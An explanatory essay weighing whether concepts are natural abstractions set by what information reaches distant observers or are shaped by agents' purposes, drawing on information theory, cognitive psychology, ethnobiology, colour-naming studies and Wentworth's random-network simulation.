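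The objection also suggests the strongest reply to the case of the two keys, which is that a thing has a different summary for each distance. A mechanic with a hand on a gearbox feels the knock of a chipped tooth, someone across the workshop hears how fast the gears are turning, and someone in the street can tell only that a machine is running. Any information that reaches the street has also passed through the workshop. Premise 3 would then mean that a mind needs the information that reaches its location, and information about the notch does reach someone with a hand on the lock.

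The online essay *Agency As a Natural Abstraction* replies with the example of a door. From across the room, you can learn whether the door is open, what shape it is and what it is made of, but nothing about its individual atoms. If you walk up to it with a microscope and base decisions on what you see, different information becomes relevant. A taxi driver on the way to the house doesn't need to know whether the door is open. According to the essay, this isn't a problem, because real agents switch easily between models. The essay claims only that there is a best model for a given "reference frame", which includes the agent's scale and task.

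### Which facts are left after each step

Suppose the locked box has a faint scratch as well as its colour and notch. The scratch is equally likely to be present or absent, independently of the other two features, and each step outward flips the report of it with probability 0.3. An observer's list includes a fact if at least 0.05 bits of information about it reach that observer.

| Steps from the box | Colour | Notch | Scratch | Facts on the list |
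|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.12 bits | colour, notch, scratch |
| 5 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | under 0.0001 bits | colour, notch |
| 20 | 1 bit | 0.0001 bits | practically 0 | colour |

Each list contains the one below it, whatever the error rates, because passing a message along can't add information about its source. A fact that meets the threshold at step 20 must have met it at every earlier step on the same route.

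When two lists come from different routes, neither has to contain the other, as in Filan's example of the house with two antennas. The whole structure is therefore more like a tree, with the object at the root and a branch for each direction.

The lists also grow quickly towards the root. At contact, the list includes every scratch and every grain of the steel, because noise has not removed anything. The argument from distance relies on noise to shorten the summaries, so it helps least where hands work. A defender can argue that individual atoms still drop out at contact, because even a finger on the steel is far from any single atom and skin responds only to the combined effect of enormous numbers of them. But this doesn't remove the scratches, many of which a finger can feel as well as it feels the notch.

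### Information by scale

In information theory, facts can also be arranged in levels by how many parts of a system share them, rather than by how far they travel. Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam (2017), in *Multiscale information theory and the marginal utility of information*, call this number the scale of the information. In a market panic, many investors sell at once, so one investor's behaviour reveals much of what the others are doing, and that information has a large scale. Information about one person's decision to sell a few shares to pay for a holiday has a small scale.

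The complexity profile C(k) is the total information that at least k parts share. An earlier version of the work, *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014), illustrates it with systems of three bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| System | C(1) | C(2) | C(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent bits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A bit, its copy and an independent bit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
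| A bit and two copies of it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two independent bits and a third that is 1 only if they differ | 2 | 2 | −1 |

The system with one copied pair takes two bits to describe. Two of its parts share one of those bits, and all three parts share nothing. In the last row's system, no single bit gives any information about another, but any two determine the third. The usual formula for what all three share then gives a negative number.

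Every row adds up to 3, the sum of the information in the separate parts. A system with more information at large scales must therefore have less at smaller scales.

Redundant information in Wentworth's sense is information with a large scale, since you can recover it from many separate parts. Under the theory, a mind with limited capacity also has a reason to prefer such information. In the system with the copied pair, one bit about the pair describes two parts, while one bit about the independent part describes only that part. This calculation doesn't involve goals, but it counts every part as equally important. Allen and colleagues allow unequal weights, such as weighting banks by their assets, and an agent's goals could set those weights.

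### Enough responses at every scale

An agent that works at several scales also needs suitable responses at each of them. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby stated the basic rule, the law of requisite variety. If a situation can take several forms that call for different responses, an agent needs at least as many responses as there are forms. Let Y be the form of the situation and X the agent's response. If each response goes with only one form, then H(Y | X) = 0, so H(X) ≥ H(Y).

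Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2025), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-Dependent Complexity*, extend the law to every scale. They match each part of the agent with the part of the environment that it has to deal with. If every part of the agent responds differently to each form of its own part of the environment, then

C_agent(n) ≥ C_environment(n) at every scale n

The older complexity profile doesn't always satisfy this law, because adding parts to a system can lower its profile at large scales when some of the shared information is negative. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam therefore define a new profile. They cut a system into two pieces, cut one of those pieces in two, and continue until every part is separate. C(1) is the information in the whole system. For larger n, C(n) is the mutual information between the two pieces made by the cut that brings the number of pieces to n. The law holds for any sequence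 of cuts, as long as the agent and its environment are cut in the same way.

One of their examples is a pair of thermostats in two rooms. Suppose each room needs heating half the time.

| | C(1) | C(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms that need heat independently | 2 | 0 |
| Rooms that always need heat together | 1 | 1 |
| Thermostats that switch independently | 2 | 0 |
| Thermostats wired to switch together | 1 | 1 |

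Thermostats wired together can't serve rooms with independent heating needs, because they have too little variety at scale 1. If the rooms always need heat at the same time, thermostats that switch independently have more total variety than the rooms require, but they still can't serve them because they have no variety at scale 2. Similarly, a national education policy can fail towns with different needs, and ants with plenty of fine-grained variety can't move a large object without coordination.

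The same trade-off applies to a hand with three fingers that can each either press or relax. Pushing a heavy box takes all three fingers together, a profile of 1, 1, 1. Exploring the lock may need each finger to move independently, a profile of 3, 0, 0. Doing both at once would take a profile of at least 3, 1, 1, which adds up to 5, but the three fingers supply only 3. The hand can still feel for the notch first and push afterwards.

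So agents have good reason to work with several levels. But the law gives only a necessary condition for success. An agent that chooses its key by the box's colour has two responses, as many as the notch requires, and still picks the right key only half the time. The environment in the law also includes only the differences that call for different responses, so calculating its profile requires knowing what the agent is trying to do.

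### When a level can do without the one below

A level of description is most useful when you can predict what happens at that level without examining the levels below it. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) compares such levels to software. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b but not on the spin of the electrons in the transistors.

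Let X be the full state of a system and Z a coarser description of it. The level Z is informationally closed if

I(past of X; future of Z) = I(past of Z; future of Z)

so someone who has watched every detail can predict the future of Z no better than someone who has watched only Z. Rosas and colleagues also define causal closure, which means that interventions at the coarse level are enough to control what happens there, and computational closure, which roughly means that the level contains all of its own processing. *Emergence*, a survey of the subject, reports that informational and causal closure turn out to be equivalent and that both are stricter than computational closure (*Emergence* (2025) covers physics, biology, sociology and computer science).

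Suppose three coins lie on a table, and every minute someone picks one at random and turns it over. If two coins show heads, the next count is one with probability 2/3 and three with probability 1/3, whichever two they are. The number of heads is therefore a closed level. "At least two heads" is not a closed level, because it doesn't distinguish two heads from three, and the probability that it will still be true in a minute depends on which it is. That probability is 1 if all three coins show heads and 1/3 if two do.

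Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, explains many closed levels by symmetry. Swapping two coins doesn't change the rule by which they move, so someone who is predicting the number of heads can ignore which coin is which. More generally, suppose a system's next state depends only on its present one, and that for every symmetry g,

P(g·x′ | g·x) = P(x′ | x)

We can then merge all the states that the symmetries turn into one another to get a closed level. Using only some of the symmetries gives a finer closed level.

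To test this, Rosas simulated networks of 400 artificial neurons that stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. One level records which letter the network is retrieving, whatever its orientation, and a finer level also records whether the letter is reflected. Such levels predicted their own state 250 steps later much better than random groupings of the same size did. Random groupings are a weak baseline, though, so the test confirms the mathematics more than it shows that these levels are the best available.

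Rosas also proves that an observer whose measurements respect the same symmetries as the system can track the coarse level using coarse measurements alone. The Telephone Theorem has no equivalent result about observers. Rosas's result could help explain how a mind with limited capacity keeps track of a much larger world. However, it applies only to minds whose senses respect the system's symmetries, and the senses of different bodies may respect different ones.

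These levels can't all be ranked from most to least detailed. With the three coins, whether the first coin shows heads is also a closed level, since it changes with probability 1/3 whatever the others show. You can't work it out from the number of heads, or the number of heads from it. *An Algebraic Framework for Hierarchical Probabilistic Abstraction* (2025) likewise allows several diverging chains of abstractions to start from the same detailed model. Two observers could therefore use fully self-contained descriptions of the same table without either description containing the other.

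Closure doesn't favour distant observers either. Along the chain leading away from the box, each copy of the colour depends only on the previous copy of the colour, and each copy of the notch only on the previous copy of the notch. Both are therefore closed, although the colour lasts forever and the notch soon fades. This helps the reply by giving the notch a legitimate place in the structure, but that place depends on the notch being self-contained, not on how far it reaches.

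### Gaps between levels

Lang, Jenner and Chan ask whether levels of abstraction are clearly separate or pass smoothly into one another, which is a different question from whether concepts within one level are discrete. For the notch, the boundary is arbitrary because it depends on the chosen threshold. The notch drops off the list at step 5 with a threshold of 0.1 bits, at step 7 with 0.05 bits and at step 10 with 0.01 bits. The signal changes no differently at these steps than at others, losing roughly a third of its remaining information at every step.

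Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam consider a very different case, a gas whose temperature is uncertain. At scale 1, its profile includes the velocity of every molecule. At the next scale, the profile drops to the information about temperature alone. It then stays almost level until the pieces are too small for a single piece to give a precise temperature. Observers who divide the gas into ten pieces will agree with those who divide it into ten thousand about what the pieces have in common.

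A similar plateau would appear around the box if the error rates were further apart. If each step misreported the notch only once in a million times, 0.92 bits about it would remain after ten thousand steps, whereas the scratch would be gone within ten. Observers between ten and ten thousand steps away would have practically the same list, and the choice of threshold would hardly matter. So the reply is right about separate levels wherever there are large gaps between the distances that different facts travel. Physics has some enormous gaps of this kind, such as the one between atoms and gears. It is much less clear whether there are gaps between the facts that a locksmith, a customer and a passer-by use.

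Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) gives a stricter test. A natural latent is a variable that accounts for everything several parts of the world have in common and that you can also recover from the separate parts. Wentworth and Lorell expect many different systems to use such variables where they exist, because a system with limited bandwidth needs the smallest variable that connects the parts, and one that can't rely on any single input needs what all the inputs share. They offer this as an intuitive argument, not a theorem.

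For the first and twentieth copies of the box's features, the colour meets both conditions almost perfectly, since the two copies share less than a thousandth of a bit about anything else. No variable comes close to meeting both conditions for the first and second copies. Their records of the notch share 0.53 bits that the colour doesn't explain. Adding the first copy's record of the notch to the summary explains those bits, but someone with only the second copy would still be 0.47 bits short of knowing that record.

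Looking repeatedly can solve the problem. Two people at the first step might each take nine independent looks at the notch, with each look wrong one time in ten. If each person goes with the majority of their own looks, each will be right 99.9 per cent of the time. Both can then tell which side the notch is on, and that side also explains why their looks agree. A short-range fact can therefore also have a natural latent, as long as agents can stay close and check it again.

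### Keys and genes

Nesting works less well for actions that connect one level with another. Suppose someone at the box chooses a key by tossing a coin. One bit records the side of the notch, another the choice of key and a third whether the lock jams. Any two of these bits determine the third, but no single bit gives any information about another. This is the system with the profile 2, 2, −1. The outcome depends on whether key and lock match, which nobody can learn by examining only one of them, however closely. Allen and colleagues show that a description can convey the negative term only implicitly, by describing the parts.

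The key also keeps the level of rooms and boxes from being closed. Whether the box will be open in a minute depends on the notch, so someone who knows about the notch can predict the room's state better than someone who knows only who is there and what they are holding.

A defender can repair this by adding one fact to the description of the room, that this key fits this box. People do the same when they label their keys. They can then predict what will happen without thinking about notches, and the room is a closed level again.

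The same repair works for genes. People with sickle-cell anaemia have inherited two copies of a gene that differs from the usual version by a single letter. A doctor who wants to predict a patient's health can add "has the sickle-cell variant" to a description that otherwise mentions only organs and symptoms. But human DNA has about three billion letters, and the nested lists don't show which ones to add. That depends on which small differences the body amplifies and which outcomes the doctor cares about.

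Rosas and colleagues give a reason to think such cases are exceptional. It is almost impossible to change the momentum of one molecule in a glass of water, but easy to warm the whole glass. An organism that has to act on its surroundings with reasonable effort will therefore mostly act on coarse levels. This argument is persuasive for water, but keys and gene-editing tools exist because they make it easy to act on one small detail, and people keep inventing more such tools.

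### Who chooses the level

If the right summary depends on where an agent is, then concepts depend on the observer, but that may be harmless. A photograph also depends on the camera's position, yet any similar camera in the same place would show the same scene. A summary for each distance could be objective in the same sense.

The reply is even weaker if the "reference frame" also includes the agent's task, as it does in *Agency As a Natural Abstraction*. It then means only that agents with the same information and the same task will form similar concepts. Someone who thinks that concepts depend entirely on decisions would agree, so the reply is a distinct claim only if the reference frame leaves out the task.

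Distance alone, without the task, can't explain everything that people at the same range do. The agent with the keys and the agent that sorts boxes by colour can have the same list of facts and use different ones. An agent's position can also depend on its goals, since a locksmith stands at the lock because the job is there. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) observes that people make causal predictions at many scales and often choose the scale that suits the task. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam say that no way of dividing a system into scales is correct in an absolute sense, but that some ways are far better than others for any particular purpose, and often for almost any conceivable one. Some levels could still be widely shared, but they would be shared because they serve so many purposes.

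Even on this reply, therefore, concepts depend on the observer. The available facts depend on the range, but the agent's goals affect which range it works at and which of those facts it keeps.

### What the weaker claim predicts

The claim that each range has its own summary can still be tested. If it is true, understanding along a single route should be easier in one direction than in the other. A locksmith has all the information about the box that a passer-by has, so the locksmith should be able to follow anything the passer-by says about it. The passer-by, however, would have to come closer to get the evidence behind some of the locksmith's words.

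Strangers who work at the same range with similar instruments should also be able to learn each other's distinctions easily, even if they have different goals. Two biologists who look at the same tissue through similar microscopes, one to cure a disease and the other to breed a better crop, should each be able to recognize the features the other points out. If they couldn't even after careful teaching, that would count against the claim.

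People should agree most about facts that stay nearly constant over a wide range, such as the temperature of a gas. Where information fades gradually, they should disagree more about where one concept ends and another begins.

But the claim doesn't predict which close-range facts, such as the notch or the scratch, will become concepts.

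## Human concepts: the structure of the world and the uses people have for it

Psychologists and anthropologists have studied which distinctions people turn into concepts, and some of their results help distinguish the two accounts. If concepts summarise the information that reaches distant observers, people should group things by features that show from far away or in many separate parts. They should also name kinds they never use, and people in different trades should group things the same way. If concepts depend on the decisions people make, people should ignore differences that don't affect what they do, regroup things when their purposes change, and group together things that share a purpose and little else.

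### Chairs and furniture

An object can be a kitchen chair, a chair and a piece of furniture, but people nearly always call it a chair. In 1958 the psychologist Roger Brown suggested that we name things at the level most useful in most situations. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976), Rosch, Mervis and colleagues called this the basic level and proposed that it is the most general level at which the members of a category still have a lot in common.

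Their theory uses a measure called cue validity, the probability that something with a given attribute belongs to a given category. A category's score is the sum of the cue validities of all the attributes its members share. Suppose a house has equal numbers of kitchen chairs, armchairs, kitchen tables and desks. All the furniture shares one attribute that nothing else has, all the chairs share four more that the tables and desks lack, and kitchen chairs have one of their own. Furniture scores 1. Chair scores 4 for its own attributes and ½ for the one it shares with tables and desks, a total of 4.5. Kitchen chair scores 1 + 4 × ½ + ¼, or 3.25, because most of what is true of kitchen chairs is also true of armchairs.

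To find out what members of real categories have in common, Rosch and colleagues asked 200 students to list attributes of things such as furniture, chairs or kitchen chairs. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. Seven judges then corrected the lists. In a second experiment, students described the muscle movements they make when using each thing. A movement counted if at least four students mentioned the same body part doing the same thing at the same point in the sequence. The table gives the average numbers of shared attributes and movements.

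| General, basic and specific categories | Attributes: general | Basic | Specific | Movements: general | Basic | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture, chair, kitchen chair | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 1 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| Tool, hammer, claw hammer | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 2 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| Clothing, socks, knee socks | 2 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 2 | 19.0 | 19.2 |
| Vehicle, car, sports car | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 | 1 | 18.0 | 18.2 |

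The names in each row are examples, and the averages also cover other categories at the same level, such as table and lamp. In every row, members of the basic-level category already share most of what members of the specific category share.

The next two experiments dealt with shape. In the first, the researchers scaled outlines of 64 objects to the same size and divided the area that two outlines shared by the area that only one of them covered. In 15 of 16 categories, two objects of the same basic kind, such as two shirts, overlapped more than objects of different kinds, such as a shirt and a shoe. In the second, students tried to identify the average of two outlines. When both outlines showed the same basic kind of object, students named it correctly for 25 of 32 drawings. When the outlines showed different kinds of furniture, clothing, vehicle or animal, students named the general category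 no better than chance unless they could still recognise one of the objects.

These results fit both accounts. People can see a chair's outline from across the room, and they make much the same movements to sit in any chair. Rosch and colleagues treat appearance and use as parts of one correlated structure, in which things that look like chairs are more likely than things that look like cats to have "functional sit-on-ableness". In their explanation of the basic level, a category should let people predict as much as possible, but it shouldn't separate things when the difference is irrelevant to their purposes. Distance might explain the first requirement, but the second refers to what people want.

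The general categories depend more on use. Students and judges agreed on a total of only ten attributes for the six general categories of fruit and man-made things, and seven of those attributes were functions. For example, a saw and a screwdriver look nothing alike, but both are tools because of what people do with them.

For trees, fish and birds, the students' basic categories were more general than Rosch and colleagues had expected. The basic category was bird, for example, rather than sparrow, because the students agreed on 14 attributes for birds in general and on average only two more for cardinals, eagles and sparrows. Rosch and colleagues wondered whether a fish specialist would know enough about trout and salmon to have a more specific basic level. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) later compared how experts categorise things inside and outside their own field. Within their field, experts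 used the more specific names as often as the basic ones and assigned things to the specific categories just as fast.

The arithmetic for the house shows how knowledge could have this effect. If someone knows three attributes peculiar to kitchen chairs instead of one, that category scores 5.25, more than the 4.5 for chairs in general, even though the light from the chair is the same.

### Names for plants nobody uses

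Rosch and colleagues took their expectation about sparrows and maples from the anthropologist Brent Berlin, who had found that the first plant names to develop in a language are at the level of oak or maple. Berlin thought people everywhere recognise much the same kinds because nature has objective gaps between them. In 1982 the anthropologist Eugene Hunn argued that he and his colleagues had neglected the practical value of these names. In *The chicken and the egg-head revisited* (1991), Berlin called the two sides intellectualists and utilitarians and defended the intellectualists.

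Much of the early evidence compared local names with scientific species. Ludwig recounts in *Revamping the Metaphysics of Ethnobiological Classification* that the biologist Ernst Mayr lived with hunters in the mountains of New Guinea who had 136 names for 137 bird species. The match is usually less close. Berlin at first found that only 34 per cent of plant names in Tzeltal, a Maya language of southern Mexico, matched a single species, and later put the figure for the main kinds at 61 per cent. Hunn got 44 per cent for Tzeltal animals. He got 92 per cent with another index, which he devised partly because many names for insects and other invertebrates match a whole genus or family rather than a single species.

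A good match shows that names follow real differences, but people might have learned those differences because they needed them, so plants without a use are a better test. Berlin and his colleagues compared Tzeltal with the closely related language Tzotzil and found 257 species with a name in both. They sorted the species by their importance to people and checked whether the two names descended from the same older word. Hunn and Brown (2011) report the counts in *Linguistic Ethnobiology*.

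| Kind of plant | Species named in both languages | Both names come from the same old word |
|---|---|---|
| Cultivated | 16 | 14 (88%) |
| Protected | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| Wild and useful | 115 | 52 (45%) |
| Wild and insignificant | 90 | 16 (18%) |

Speakers of both languages had names for all the species in the sample, even though over a third had no significant use. This is hard to explain if people name only what they need. But use seems to help names last, because people replaced the names of unimportant plants much more often over the roughly eight centuries since the languages separated. The sample includes only plants named in both languages, so it can't show how many useless plants have no name.

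There are similar cases among animals. The Ndumba of Papua New Guinea, with whom Terence Hays lived for 16 months, distinguish kinds of snakes although they kill all snakes on sight and eat none. They also distinguish kinds of butterflies, which they don't use and which, to them, "just are".

Hays (1982), in *Utilitarian/Adaptationist Explanations of Folk Biological Classification*, warns that it is hard to decide what counts as a use. Hunters may look for a tree because the animals they want like its fruit, and people may avoid felling another tree because they believe felling it would bring harm. If two flowers are equally good for decoration but someone chooses between them by mood, a determined utilitarian could call that a difference in use. If use is defined this loosely, no named plant could count against the utilitarian theory.

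The gaps in people's names for living things support Hunn's view. Most languages have no names for the great majority of beetles. Speakers of Sahaptin, a language of the American Northwest, told Hunn that many of the wild flowers covering a hillside in spring were "just flowers". The Aguaruna of Peru, however, name more than 60 varieties of manioc, a root crop. Hunn and Brown conclude that people usually develop a larger vocabulary for practical reasons, in which they include medicine, beauty, religion and ecology. They also note that people name large organisms more precisely than small ones. Distance would explain this, since more people can see a deer from across a valley than can see a beetle, but large animals also tend to matter more to people.

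Using things can draw people's attention to a natural division that observers with other interests overlook. For example, elders on the Columbia Plateau distinguished a root they liked to eat from one they considered fit only for groundhogs. The standard guide to the region's plants listed both as a single species, but later laboratory work showed that they were two.

Ludwig's conclusion leaves room for both sides. Organisms differ in appearance, ancestry and way of life, and the gaps between them in these respects don't always coincide. People with different interests can therefore mark different gaps without anyone being wrong. Jaguars stand apart from other animals by every standard, so both biologists and the indigenous peoples who live near jaguars recognise them as a kind. Posey and Plenderleith similarly agreed with Hunn that researchers had neglected practical concerns, but thought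 his attack on Berlin's approach was needlessly polemical.

The anthropologist Scott Atran gave a third explanation, that people agree because they all have human minds. Many cultures have a category like "tree", although trees are not a single group in scientific classification. Randall and Hunn, in *do life-forms evolve or do uses for life?*, questioned whether such broad categories arise in the same way everywhere. For narrower kinds, Atran, Estin and colleagues compared Americans with Maya who manage forests and found that both groups give special status to kinds such as oak and robin. They attribute this partly to an evolved tendency to think that each kind of living thing has a hidden essence, even without much experience of it. If they are right, agreement among human cultures is weaker evidence for natural abstractions than it looks, because another kind of mind might lack that tendency.

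### Landscapers, taxonomists and maintenance workers

Comparing people who do different jobs with the same trees is a cleaner test than comparing people from different cultures. Sotala's navigators and chart-readers, for example, differed in much more than their tools. In *Categorization and Reasoning among Tree Experts*, Medin, Lynch and colleagues (1997) asked three kinds of American experts to sort trees into groups. Taxonomists and park maintenance workers both sorted largely by biological form, although they gave different weight to different features. Landscapers instead grouped trees by what they were good for, such as planting along a street.

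So far this favours the decision account, since all the experts could see the same leaves and bark. The experts then judged which trees would share an unfamiliar property, such as a disease. The taxonomists and maintenance workers reasoned in line with the groups they had made, but the landscapers relied on biological relationships instead, mainly on whether the trees belonged to the same genus, such as oak or maple. The landscapers evidently had at least two ways of grouping trees and used the one that suited the question.

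This is close to Wentworth's view that minds with different values choose from the same set of abstractions. But that set has to include some categories that come from people's purposes as well as those that come from biology. For example, "street tree" depends on where people want shade and how much salt, exhaust and pruning they expect a tree to tolerate.

Purposes may also affect which trees seem typical. Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Tall is typical*, asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate how good an example of a tree each of 48 trees was. The experts tended to favour very tall trees over average ones, while the novices favoured familiar ones. If a category summarises its members, both groups should instead have favoured the tree most like all the others.

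Expertise can matter more than culture. In a study by Proffitt, Coley and Medin (2000), American tree experts heard that one new disease had affected two similar trees and another had affected two dissimilar ones. They judged which disease was more likely to affect all trees. Most American undergraduates choose the disease found in the dissimilar pair, because it already affects trees that differ more from each other. The tree experts did not favour that pair, and neither did the Itza' Maya of Guatemala in an earlier study. Someone who knows trees can think about how a disease would spread, which depends on where the trees grow as well as how alike they are.

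*A bird's eye view* (Bailenson, Shum and colleagues, 2002) found much the same pattern with birds. American bird experts, American students and Itza' Maya broadly agreed in how they sorted birds, but the American experts sorted them more like the Maya than like the students. People from very different cultures can therefore come to agree when they pay close attention to the same animals. Either account could explain why, since the birds have the same visible structure for everyone, and both the experts and the Maya have reasons to study it.

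### Things to save from a fire

Barsalou (1983), in *Ad hoc categories*, studied categories that people put together to achieve a goal, such as things to sell at a garage sale or things to save from a burning house. Children, a dog, a passport and a box of photographs all belong to the second category but otherwise have almost nothing in common. Such categories cut across the clusters of correlated attributes that Rosch and colleagues described.

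Barsalou found that ad hoc categories, such as things to sell at a garage sale, are much less established in memory than categories such as fruit or furniture. People find it harder to think of members when they hear the category, and seeing a member, such as a chair, seldom makes them think of the category. But people judge some members of an ad hoc category to be better examples than others as readily as they do with fruit.

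Storing all these categories in advance would make little sense, because twenty objects in a room can form over a million sets (2²⁰), and a goal could pick out any of them. This supports the reply that an agent with many goals should learn about the world and work out each grouping when it needs one.

Yee (2019), in *Abstraction and concepts*, describes a related distinction between dense and sparse categories. Members of a dense category, such as race cars, share many features that go together, so a child can learn the category by noticing overall similarity. Members of a sparse category, such as red things, share few features, so a child has to attend to the relevant one and ignore the rest, an ability that develops gradually. An ad hoc category, such as things to save, can be even sparser. Its members may belong together because their owner would miss them, which no one could learn by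 examining the objects alone.

Ad hoc categories pass most of the earlier test for concepts. People can recognise new members, draw conclusions and explain the category to a neighbour. The categories do less well on recall, and many last no longer than the simplified mazes that people construct to plan a route. Some purposes recur, though. Hays lists edible plants, weeds and pets among special-purpose classifications, which serve a limited activity or interest. A weed is roughly a plant that someone doesn't want where it is growing. Gardeners easily remember this concept, even though a poppy can be a weed in a wheat field and a flower in a garden.

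### Colour words

Information about colour easily reaches distant observers, but colour doesn't come in separate kinds as oaks and maples do. Green blends into blue. Languages divide the range differently, and some use one word for both.

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, treat these differences as solutions to a compression problem. A speaker has an idea of a colour, M, and chooses a word, W. The listener uses the word to work out the colour, U. An efficient set of colour words minimises

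I(M; W) − β I(W; U)

The first term is the complexity of the vocabulary, which grows as speakers make finer distinctions. The second is how much information a listener gets from the words, and β sets the weight of that information relative to complexity. Genewein and colleagues applied a similar trade-off to decisions, with reward in place of accurate communication.

The model came close to the naming systems of English and the 110 languages in the World Color Survey, whose speakers had named a standard set of coloured chips. Small differences in β accounted for much of the variation between languages. As β rises, new categories appear in a series of fairly abrupt changes. The model also predicts soft boundaries and regions of colour that people name inconsistently, and real languages have both.

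The distance in the model measures how alike two colours look to the human eye, which reduces the visible spectrum to three signals. The model also needs an estimate of how often people want to communicate each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues derived this estimate from the naming data.

Gibson, Futrell and colleagues (2017), in *Color naming across languages reflects color use*, concentrate on this need. (The first author is Edward Gibson, not the Gibson who coined "affordance".) They measured how uncertain a listener remains about a colour c after hearing its name:

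S(c) = Σ P(w | c) log₂ [1 / P(c | w)]

where the sum runs over the words w. In all 110 languages, listeners could identify warm colours, such as reds and yellows, more precisely than cool ones, such as blues and greens. The team also analysed a large collection of photographs in which people had marked the main objects, and the objects tended to be warmer in colour than their backgrounds. People talk more about objects than about sky and leaves, so a language gains more from precise words for warm colours.

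An example with eight equally spaced shades, four warm and four cool, shows the effect of need. Two languages each have only three words for these shades. The first splits the warm shades into two pairs, with a word for each pair, and uses its third word for all four cool shades. The second divides the eight shades as evenly as it can, into groups of two, three and three.

| How often people mention warm shades | Average uncertainty with detailed warm words | Average uncertainty with even groups |
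|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 1.50 bits | 1.44 bits |
| Three-quarters of the time | 1.25 bits | 1.31 bits |

A vocabulary that divides colors evenly is better when people mention every shade equally often, but one with finer distinctions among warm colors is better when they mostly talk about warm-colored things, even though the light is the same in both cases.

Gibson and colleagues also compared English speakers and Bolivian Spanish speakers with the Tsimane', who live by hunting, gathering and small-scale farming in the Bolivian Amazon. The Tsimane' named colours less consistently and were less likely to mention colour when they described familiar objects. They used colour words more for artificially coloured objects than for natural ones. This makes sense if colour words are mainly for telling things apart. Most ripe bananas are yellow, so calling one yellow adds little, but a colour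 word may be the only way to say which of two plastic cups one wants.

The argument about warm colours has since weakened. In *Color Naming Reflects Both Perceptual Structure and Communicative Need* (2019), Zaslavsky and colleagues showed that the structure of human colour perception could explain the advantage of warm colours without assuming a greater need to talk about them. But perception did not fully explain how languages name colours, and they found signs of communicative need in the rest of the pattern. Both factors therefore seem to matter, although not for the reason Gibson's team first gave.

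### Predicted, permitted or missed

Far-reaching information *predicts* a concept if we would expect someone with only that information, and no particular purpose, to form it. It *permits* a concept if the same person could form it after learning what others want or how their bodies work. It *misses* a concept if the person would also need facts about the thing it applies to that never reach a distant observer.

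| Type of concept | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct living kinds, such as jaguar | Predicts | Many visible traits go together, and people name even some kinds they don't use |
| Basic-level objects, such as chair | Predicts | Outlines of the same kind of object already overlap |
| Whether sparrow or bird is the basic level | Permits | It depends on what the person knows |
| General categories of artefacts, such as tool | Permits | Members share functions more than looks |
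| Trade categories, such as street tree | Permits | Experts who see the same trees sort them by different criteria |
| Ad hoc categories, such as things to save from a fire | Permits | The goal picks out the members |
| Colour words | Permits | Colours form a continuum, which languages divide differently |
| "Climbable" | Permits | Two people can see the same stair but have different legs |
| Properties known by handling, such as a burr on a blade | Misses | People often have to touch the thing to detect them |

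A concept can fall between these rows. Someone who knows that a family wants to save its photographs must also know which closed box they are in to save them, so a distant observer sometimes misses part of an ad hoc category too.

A visitor with no interest in sitting could probably learn to group chairs by their shape, but chairs have that shape because people made them to sit on. So even where the information that reaches distant observers predicts the category, use helps to explain it, which isn't true of jaguars.

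Distance predicts two of the nine concepts in the table, but this proportion may not hold for human concepts in general, because nobody has drawn a random sample of them and research has favoured one kind. *Are There Kinds of Concepts?* (Medin, Lynch and Solomon, 2000) points out that past studies dealt almost exclusively with nouns for objects. Rosch and colleagues chose common concrete nouns that fit neatly into a hierarchy, and used outlines because people can recognise objects from them. A study that began with the words joiners, nurses and cooks use at work might have found far more concepts that people learn with their hands.

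## What neural networks learn from text, from images and from acting

A joiner learns about wood by reading, looking and planing boards, and it is hard to tell which concepts came from which source. Researchers can separate these sources for a neural network because they control what information it receives. The most direct test of Wentworth's theory is simpler because it involves no learner.

### Two distant regions of a random network

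In 2021, Wentworth simulated a random network of causes and effects (not a neural network) for *Computing Natural Abstractions*. It has 50,000 variables spread over a flat surface, with causal arrows only between neighbours, so most pairs are many steps apart. Each variable is a weighted sum of the variables that point to it, plus its own random noise. Wentworth picked regions of about 110 variables and calculated how many numbers it takes to summarise all the information one region contains about another region far away.

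In this kind of network, covariances capture all the information that two regions share. The covariance of two variables measures how strongly they rise and fall together. We can put the covariances in a table, with a row for each variable in the first region and a column for each variable in the second. If the first region affects the second only through the total of its variables, that total is a sufficient summary, and every row is a multiple of one basic row. If two separate totals matter, every row is a mixture of two basic rows. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, finds how many such patterns a table contains and how large each one is.

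For the first pair of regions, which had 109 and 129 variables, the largest pattern had a size of about 600,000, the second 122 and the third 0.19. The rest were around 0.001 or smaller, which Wentworth attributed to rounding errors. The summary therefore needed at most seven numbers, and probably about three. When he paired the first region with a third one, the summary again needed about three numbers and at most eight. Two of these numbers were almost the same as before, with correlations of about 0.996.

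In Wentworth's random world, distant places mostly receive the same information. This supports the theory, because a summary that serves every place would have to be long if each place received different information, as when each of a hundred cables carries a different bit to a different town. The summary also stayed the same size when he enlarged the region, although the region's boundary grew. The summary was larger, at 10 or 12 numbers, in a network where any variable could be linked to any other and nothing was far from anything else.

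The count of three depends on treating very small patterns as zero, but variables with a small covariance can share a lot of information. Two variables with standard deviations of 1,000 and a correlation of 0.1 have a covariance of 100,000, but they share only 0.007 bits. Two variables with standard deviations of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.99 have a covariance of about 0.25 and share 2.8 bits. Some of the patterns Wentworth discarded as rounding errors could therefore be real and informative.

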